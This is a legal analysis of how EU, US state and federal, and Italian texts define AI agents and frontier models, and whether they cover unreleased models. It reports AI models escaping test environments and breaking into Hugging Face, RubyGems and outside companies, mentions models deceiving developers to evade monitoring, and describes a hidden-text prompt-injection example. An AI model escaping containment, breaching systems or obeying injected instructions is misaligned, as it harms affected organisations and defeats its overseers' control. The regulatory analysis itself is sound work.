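Hacker and Holweg mainly propose moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that divides a task among agents, passes information between them and resolves conflicts. Each agent may work as intended while the group produces a result that nobody wanted. For example, a purchasing agent that orders whenever stock looks low and a warehouse agent that hides reserved stock could together order far more printer paper than is needed. Under the draft guidelines, such a group would be assessed as a whole, but only if it served a high-risk purpose.

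Their proposal accepts the Act's definition of an AI system and asks for "distinct obligations" for agents. But a law that imposes special duties on agents has to identify them, so an objection to the duties also raises the question of how to define an agent. It might be enough to place the duties on whoever operates software that assigns tasks to several AI systems. This narrower rule would leave single agents out and avoid most disputes about autonomy.

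Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the Act for listing familiar security attacks, such as corrupted training data, but overlooking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an applicant could write "rank this person first" in white letters on a white page. The Act's list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers prompt injection. The scope may be a bigger problem than the wording, because the list applies to high-risk systems, and these do not include an AI travel agent that reads a hotel page containing hidden instructions.

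The Commission has become more confident in public even though its written position is still preliminary. After several AI models broke out of test environments in 2026, legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend, as reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). On 9 October Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Her claim is strong if it means only that the Act applies to agents, but much weaker for agents outside the high-risk class, whose builders have few duties beyond the prohibitions and transparency rules.

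### If only one of the two laws defines agents

Duties under the AI Act would still depend on whether a product is an AI system and what it is for, so CADA's definition would not change them. The assistant that screens applicants would be high-risk whether or not it met CADA's five conditions.

The Commission could then no longer explain the word "typically" by the lack of a legal definition of an agent, since EU law would contain one. But Lagodinsky's question would remain unanswered, because a product outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system would also fall outside CADA's definition of an agent.

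CADA and the draft guidelines could also count agents differently. CADA treats a coordinated set of systems as one agent regardless of its purpose, while the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A company's team of four AI travel agents could therefore be a single agent in an application for EU funding and four separate AI systems under the AI Act. This mismatch is harmless as long as only one of the laws imposes duties on the companies concerned.

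The breadth of CADA's definition would matter more if other laws adopted it. EU drafters aim for consistent terms, so the definition would be the obvious starting point for any later rules on agents, and its similarity to the OECD's wording would be another reason to use it. If lawmakers took up Hacker and Holweg's call for special obligations and used this definition to set their scope, the obligations might cover robot vacuum cleaners. Lawmakers would do better to decide first which harms the obligations should prevent, and then define the agents that can cause those harms.

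## Whether EU definitions reach models that have not been released

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and one of Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

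The AI Act mainly regulates products on the market. These incidents happened during the developers' own tests, so it is disputed whether the Act covered them, even though the harm occurred outside the laboratory.

### The exclusions for research and testing

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) adds that the whole Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The word "testing" is the main difficulty for the Commission. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers raised it in October.

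The exemption in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. One example is a hospital trying out a diagnostic program on patients. A developer that planned a sealed test and lost control of it is not running such a trial, even if its model has broken into a real company and is therefore operating in real-world conditions. The exception probably doesn't help the Commission much in that case.

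Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company testing a model it hopes to sell has a weak claim to this exemption, because research is not the sole purpose. The claim is stronger for a company that builds a model only to help its staff design later models. Pistillo (2025) pays particular attention to this exemption in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary on models that companies use only internally, and treats the Act's coverage of such models as an open question.

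### From pre-training to retirement

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, that lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and ends when the provider retires the model. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a very large body of data.

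Recital 114 of the AI Act expects providers to take measures along a model's entire lifecycle but does not specify when that lifecycle begins. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. They count everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle. The guidelines cover the model's use but do not mention its retirement, so treating retirement as the end of the lifecycle extends the guidelines slightly.

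Other parts of the Act fit this reading. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it usually knows this before training ends. The duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's development, and recital 114 calls for evaluations before the model first reaches the market. These provisions would have little effect if a model in development were completely outside the Act. In practice, a developer also has to begin assessing risks before the day of release.

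The word "provider" weakens the case that the definitions cover unreleased models. Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly says that companies must comply if they are "providers placing such a model on the Union market". A model's lifecycle determines how long its provider's duties last, but it does not make a company a provider if the company never releases the model in the EU.

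The Commission's guidelines partly cover unreleased models by considering the developer's intention. When the duties began to apply in August 2025, the Commission expected notifications from companies that were training models "with a view to" placing them on the market. This test works for a developer with a release date, but it works badly when plans change. After an accident, a company could say that the model had only ever been an experiment, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise from internal documents.

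Recital 97 supports both readings. It states that the duties for general-purpose models should apply once a model is on the market, but also that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack. A court might still accept the Commission's view if it started from the Act's purpose, as the Court of Justice did in the airline passenger case, but not if it found the wording plain. EU courts also require a clear legal basis for penalties, which favours the companies.

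### Four kinds of unreleased model

"Unreleased" covers several situations, and the lifecycle reading works better in some than in others. The table assumes that each model is capable enough to have systemic risk.

| Model at the time of the incident | Strict reading of the exclusions | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| In testing, with a release in the EU planned | Outside until release | Inside since the start of pre-training |
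| Test version of a model already on the EU market | Outside, if the version counts as a separate model | Inside, as the same model |
| Unreleased, but essential to a service the company sells in the EU | Outside, because nobody else receives the model | Inside, because this use counts as placing on the market |
| Experiment that the company never releases or uses in its services | Outside | Probably outside, because there is no provider |

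The Commission's case is strongest in the second row. Under the guidelines, successive stages of development count as the same model. If a company has already released one version in the EU, a new version built on the same pre-training run is therefore a model already on the market, and the exclusions for research before release no longer apply to it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models in the Hugging Face incident included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol or another version from the same pre-training run was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI was already the model's provider. This reasoning would not cover a model from a new pre-training run.

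The third row is based on an example in the guidelines, where the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that checks every request to a public chatbot would count as on the market. One that occasionally helps an engineer write code for the chatbot probably would not, and one that writes most of the code is a borderline case.

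Internal use matters because companies often work with their models for some time before releasing them. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. But the Act defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a company that uses its own model has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The Act covers internal use more directly for AI systems, since "putting into service" includes a developer's first use of its own system in the EU, but it has no equivalent term for models.

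The fourth row shows a gap. A company could train a very capable model, test it, lose control of it and delete it without becoming a provider under the Act. Neither the guidelines nor the Act's definition of a provider supports covering this case, although the Commission's general statement about the entire lifecycle seems to include it.

### Do market powers help?

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend to a model under test. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around events such as placing on the market. He also points to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which governs compensation for harm from defective products and lets a manufacturer argue that a product left the manufacturer's control against its will. Gori asks whether such a defence should be enough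 for an AI developer, or whether authorities should examine what the developer did to prevent a model's escape.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the legal powers exist and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He says these powers include restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". That wording leaves Gori's question open, because a recall does not affect a model that the company has not released.

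Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but thinks companies could get around it by saying that they have fixed the fault or that they have shut the model down and switched to another. He is more interested in measures that would prevent the next incident, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. He also suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the voluntary code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents.

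Pandit's approach suits these incidents better than a recall, because the danger arose from how the developers ran their tests. But its legal force depends on whether the Act's duties apply to the model. If they do not, the code gives the Commission little power over it.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, when the unit responsible for evaluating the models had 36 staff, according to Stan. By late September it had sent its first formal requests for information, which covered protection against security threats, independent external testing, and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break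 out of. She was speaking to the Act's scientific panel, which held a special meeting that day on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents themselves, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, Constantin reported, citing Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

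In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The Act requires such reports only from providers of models with systemic risk, so the Commission must believe that the Act already applied to at least one of the models under test.

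It must also believe that the event was a "serious incident". For general-purpose models, the European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and mentions cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters elsewhere. The quoted wording most naturally describes attacks on the developer, but it is wide enough to include an attack by the developer's model on somebody else. An event that is not such a breach would have to cause one of the harms the Act lists for AI systems, such as serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

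The dates could cause a further dispute, because the May incident and the Hugging Face breach both happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that had already applied for a year. Its guidelines provide for fines against providers that were not fully compliant on that date. A missing report or an inadequate risk assessment could still have been a violation in August, but fining a company for the escape alone would be harder.

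In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, several organisations and two members of Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about matters such as compute, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

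The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the breach would lie in what the provider failed to assess, so the Commission would not have to show that the test itself was a regulated activity. It would still have to show that the company was the provider of the model concerned.

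A draft procedural regulation from March 2026 would let the Commission investigate before opening proceedings (PPC Land, 2026). It could demand a model's parameters and source code, and the same levels of access as the developer's employees have. These powers would be useful for examining a model that has not been released. In urgent cases, the Commission could also order interim measures, but the draft's example, keeping a model off the market, would not stop the developer from testing it internally.

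### A definition without a market condition

CADA's definition of frontier AI can cover unreleased models because it does not mention the market and has no exclusion for research. This is necessary in a funding law, since most of the projects it supports would not yet have a product.

If a law used the same definition to impose safety duties, it would cover the experiment in the fourth row of the table. It would also remove the incentive to call a model experimental after an accident. But lawmakers could not simply copy the clause, because the market condition in the AI Act also identifies who owes the duties and connects a foreign company to the EU. A new law would have to put the duties on the developer and specify another connection to the EU, such as training the model there, selling any other model there, or causing damage to an organisation there. A connection based on damage would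 arise too late to require precautions before a test.

Lawmakers would also need to consider the legal basis, because the single-market power behind the AI Act is harder to invoke for a model that no one intends to sell. They could argue that a model that hacks European companies disrupts the market whether or not it is for sale.

It would also be unclear when the definition starts to apply, because nobody knows whether a partly trained model approaches the state of the art until someone tests it, and these incidents happened during testing. With a compute threshold, the developer would know the date in advance. Lawmakers could use one to apply duties on secure testing and incident reporting from the start of pre-training, and delay duties to inform customers until release. University researchers with small models would then stay outside the law without a general exemption for research.

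## American definitions of frontier models

American lawmakers mostly define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's, and use the developer's revenue to decide which duties apply. Neither state considers how a model compares with its competitors or lets officials add a model that falls below the threshold. A federal executive order of June 2026 instead uses a secret test of hacking ability, while two proposals from members of the House of Representatives keep California's threshold and add further tests of the developer's size.

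### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The text on the legal database Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Because integer operations count, a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic.

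SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This is almost exactly the definition that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and gave up in the final negotiations on the AI Act. The definition depends partly on what the developer designed the model for, so a model built only to design proteins would be outside SB 53 even if it were trained with 10^27 operations.

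A language model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations exceeds the EU's threshold fivefold. If its developer places it on the EU market, the AI Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not apply to the same model, however well it performs, because it was trained with only half the compute that defines a frontier model there. DLA Piper (2025) traces California's higher threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

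The two totals can also differ for the same model because the European Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, while SB 53 mentions only training and later modifications. If the developer in the example had used another 6 × 10^25 operations to generate such data, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 in the EU but probably still 5 × 10^25 in California.

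SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, even if it never sells the model, whereas under the AI Act it becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably stays outside SB 53, because it has not used that much compute itself. This leaves a gap like the one in the EU guidelines. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is clearly its frontier developer.

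### Duties by revenue

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year. The table shows which duties depend on this figure, based on summaries by McGuireWoods (2025) and the National Law Review.

| Rule in SB 53 | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
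|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
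| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and little revenue must still publish a report and disclose incidents, but under this clause the state's Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty if it fails to do so.

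SB 53 covers models under test more clearly than the AI Act does, but few accidents in testing would meet its definition of a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no one reported any injuries, so the breach would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But that part excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

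### A yearly review of the definitions

California's legislators expected the number in SB 53 to become outdated. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The aim is for "frontier model" to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a relative standard much like CADA's.

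The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A numerical threshold meets all three criteria better than a comparison with the best models, so the most likely change is a higher threshold. The department must adopt a federal definition where one exists and fits the purposes of SB 53.

These recommendations would take effect only if the state legislature enacted them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, much as the Commission can change the EU's threshold. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, listed no completed review in August 2026.

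A question for the first review is whether California should keep its threshold of 10^26 operations. Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way writes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026) that only a handful of models were thought to have passed it, and he cites a projection of 239 by 2030. If California kept the threshold until then, most of its "frontier models" would be well behind the frontier.

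### New York and the distilled model

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The original text, on the New York State Senate's website, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

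This clause covered distilled models, which compute thresholds can miss. For example, a student model might be trained with 4 × 10^24 operations on the outputs of a parent that met both conditions. At the chip speed assumed in the European Commission's guidelines, this training would take about 2.2 million chip-hours and, at $2.50 an hour, cost $5.5 million. The student would therefore have counted as a frontier model with 4% of the compute otherwise required.

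The New York State Senate's text defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so applying the clause would have required comparing the two models. The act's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would therefore have made a frontier model without having any duties under the act.

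Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after reaching a deal with legislators to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced New York's definitions with California's and removed distilled models from the text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms. A distilled model now counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Hochul's complaint about specificity applies to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but legislators could have tightened that phrase and kept the clause on distilled models.

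The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the remaining differences from SB 53. In New York, developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also file a statement about their ownership every two years and help pay for the office that supervises them. The act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Unlike SB 53, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

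Illinois has since passed a third state law. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock describes the law's transparency rules as substantially identical to California's. The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

### The June order's "covered frontier model"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model should be designated a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether to designate a model after consulting other officials.

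Those words could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides on individual models, or both. Since developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, the director probably does both. An official therefore applies a test of capability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order contains no definition that a developer could use. The agencies had until 1 August to supply the details.

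The order's test does not depend on compute, revenue or generality. A small model that only found and exploited software flaws could qualify, although it would not be frontier AI under CADA or a frontier model under California law. A model that could help someone create a dangerous biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. This is easier to defend than it would be in a law with penalties, because participation is voluntary. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*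 (2026) says developers and officials may also disagree about which models qualify.

The definition does not limit the government's other powers either. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users. The controls did not depend on whether Fable 5 was a covered frontier model, and the government lifted them about three weeks later.

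### Two proposals from the House of Representatives

On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They were seeking public comment and had not yet introduced the text in Congress, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Bullock finds that parts of the draft copy SB 53 almost word for word.

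The draft keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test for large developers. Unlike the state laws, it counts a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A well-funded laboratory with a model above the threshold but no sales would therefore have no duties under the draft, whereas in California it must at least publish a report and disclose incidents. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so California probably could not enforce those duties during that period. From 2028, a federal official would issue yearly recommendations on updating the definitions.

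Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee. The bill uses the same compute threshold and sorts developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

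Large developers would have to publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. For very large developers, a licensed independent organisation would also assess whether the framework and the measures under it are adequate.

A developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large under the federal bill. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not be a large developer under either the bill or California's law. A company with $60 million in revenue over three years and $1.5 billion in spending would be large under the federal bill but far below California's threshold.

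The bill would let an official in the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the official could not do.

The FRONTIER Act would cover accidents in testing better than SB 53 does, because loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Under the bill, a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a developer might argue that a model in a sealed test is neither. That argument would probably fail, because American courts read "interstate commerce" very broadly. The bill's definition of a frontier developer also needs editing, because it refers to a "subsection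 (l)" in a list that uses numbers instead of letters.

The table compares the tests and their status in early December 2026.

| Text | What brings a model or developer within it | Kind of test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million a year | Compute, then revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Compute, then revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
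| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark and the NSA director's determination | Capability and official decision | In force, voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; more duties above $500 million | Compute and revenue | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations; more duties at two levels of revenue and spending | Compute, then revenue and spending | Pending in House committees |

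### Regulating the company instead of the model

In these state laws and House proposals, money matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, drops the compute threshold and would cover any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 36 months. These developers would have to publish a safety and security framework setting out which of their models could be dangerous, how they test them, and when they would stop training or releasing them.

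Ball's stated reason is that transparency rules for only the largest developers give the public insight "without burdening small business and startups". Spending also has practical advantages over compute, because large companies already keep audited accounts and cannot leave the class by distilling their models or moving work from training to when a model answers. The law would cover the model with 5 × 10^25 operations if its developer spent enough. The developer would decide which models its framework covers, but would have to give reasons for leaving any out.

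Defining the frontier is still difficult, though. Ball counts only spending on research meant to produce general systems with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company whose engineers work on both a chatbot and an advertising system would have to decide how much of their pay to count towards the chatbot. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting all spending on AI development. It can count this broadly because it covers only developers that have also trained a frontier model.

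The main objection to Ball's approach is that danger does not depend on the size of the company. If a firm of 30 people spent $20 million on a distilled model that gives expert help with making a biological weapon, Ball's draft would not require it to have a framework. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the firm either, because its training would use far fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball's draft would leave the firm to ordinary negligence law, which he considers better suited to a fast-changing technology than fixed rules or licences. Negligence law gives the firm a reason to be careful, but the firm could not pay for a disaster that cost billions.

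Size tests would give only brief warning of new dangers. Their defenders can argue that these dangers usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so everyone else could learn of them from those companies' frameworks. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $20 million in a little under four years, even if chips became no cheaper. Distillation could shorten the delay further.

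Sexton wants a federal law that combines a training threshold with the power to designate models by capability, as the AI Act does. An authority could then regulate a small firm with a capable model without imposing duties on every start-up. It would still have to find out about the model, though, and a firm with no duty to report has little reason to tell it.

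## Definitions of AI agents in Italy, the United States and official guidance

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft law on AI agents on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as a bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July. It concerns agents that people use to shop, post or manage their accounts online. The bill is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft does not define "AI agent", but it does define a "custodial user agent", based on whom the software acts for. Warner's office describes the term "AI agent" only in a booklet about his AI bills.

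### Software that follows rules

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions with minimal human oversight to reach a defined goal. The system can act "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives". Because of the word "or", a system that only follows rules can meet this last condition.

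Suppose a script bids in online auctions, adding a dollar whenever another bidder goes higher and stopping at $50. It reads the price, acts on preset rules, runs unattended and has a defined goal. Whether it is an agent depends on whether applying a rule counts as making a decision. In everyday speech it hardly does, because the script's author decided beforehand.

On a narrower reading, the rules are limits within which the system still makes choices. An AI shopping assistant told never to spend more than $50 follows a preestablished rule but chooses what to buy. The words "artificial intelligence" might also exclude the script. The draft law takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute that refers to "model inference", and the script contains no model. But the booklet doesn't mention that definition. Under CADA, the script could not be an agent because it is not an AI system.

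The booklet has no legal force, so its loose wording does no harm, but a statute that used the same sentence should omit "rules or".

### An agent defined by its user's permission

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* defines a custodial user agent as "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

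This definition does not require an agent to use AI. The auction script would probably qualify if its user had expressly authorised it to bid on a large marketplace. The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so the script's author would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the script could use the marketplace's interface for agents.

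| Software | Booklet's description of an AI agent | Draft's custodial user agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auction script, authorised for a large marketplace | Only if applying a rule is a decision | Probably |
| AI shopping assistant, authorised for the same marketplace | Yes | Yes |
| The same assistant, authorised only for a shop with 2 million customers | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's test agents that broke into Hugging Face | Yes | No |

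Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he presented the bill, but no user had authorised the agents involved to deal with the site. A separate proposal in his package, the Secure AI Development Act, addresses this danger. It would require frontier models to undergo tests led by the NSA before release.

Authorisation is easier to check than autonomy, because a document should prove it. Authorisation also makes agents easier to count, because a traveller's assistant and an airline's agent act for different parties. The assistant needs the user's express permission to hand its authority to another company's AI, which then owes the same duties as the assistant.

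A provider could leave the class by not completing the paperwork, but its agent would lose guaranteed access to large platforms, so most providers have a reason to qualify. The incentive is weaker for providers of agents that control the user's browser and click as the user would. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not address this design. Such an agent can fit the definition of a custodial user agent, and the bill's duties apply to every such agent. But providers have to register only for access through the special interface, so the FTC might never learn of an agent that works through the browser.

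### Duties on a piece of software

Large platforms would have to let users send an agent "on the same terms as a user" and give competing agents access equivalent to that of their own. In return, a custodial user agent must:

- protect the user's data and never use it for advertising or profiling
- avoid benefiting at the user's expense, causing foreseeable harm or departing from the user's directions and reasonable expectations
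- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

Users cannot waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. The FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine.

The U.S. Senate draft puts the duties on the agent itself, although software cannot pay a fine. The provider must take "reasonable measures" so that its agents comply. A "pattern or practice" of violations counts against the provider, but the draft is less clear about a single purchase that breaks the rules. One clause has the FTC remove a provider from the register if its agent "has violated" the duties, while another attributes violations to the provider only if they form a pattern. The AI Act avoids placing duties on software by assigning them to providers and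 deployers.

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The agent may have departed from the user's reasonable expectations, but the bill doesn't determine whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the loss. It also doesn't determine when an agent can bind its user to a contract.

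The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. A contract remains valid even if such an agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The definition covers both the auction script and the AI assistant, which suits the law's purpose of keeping people from escaping a contract merely because a machine was involved. Courts would still have to decide whether the expensive hotel booking is attributable to the traveller.

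Warner's scheme also needs technology that lets platforms verify a user's permission and cancel it immediately. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would have to find suitable protocols or write new standards. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* concludes that the scheme's prerequisites are not yet in place.

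### Italy's decrees

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 required the government to adapt national law to the AI Act. The cabinet approved two draft decrees on 10 June 2026 and gave them final approval on 4 August. One, Legislative Decree 160/2026, covers policing and liability, and its rules have applied since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The other, Legislative Decree 179/2026, covers training and the powers of national authorities, and has been in force since 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* (2026).

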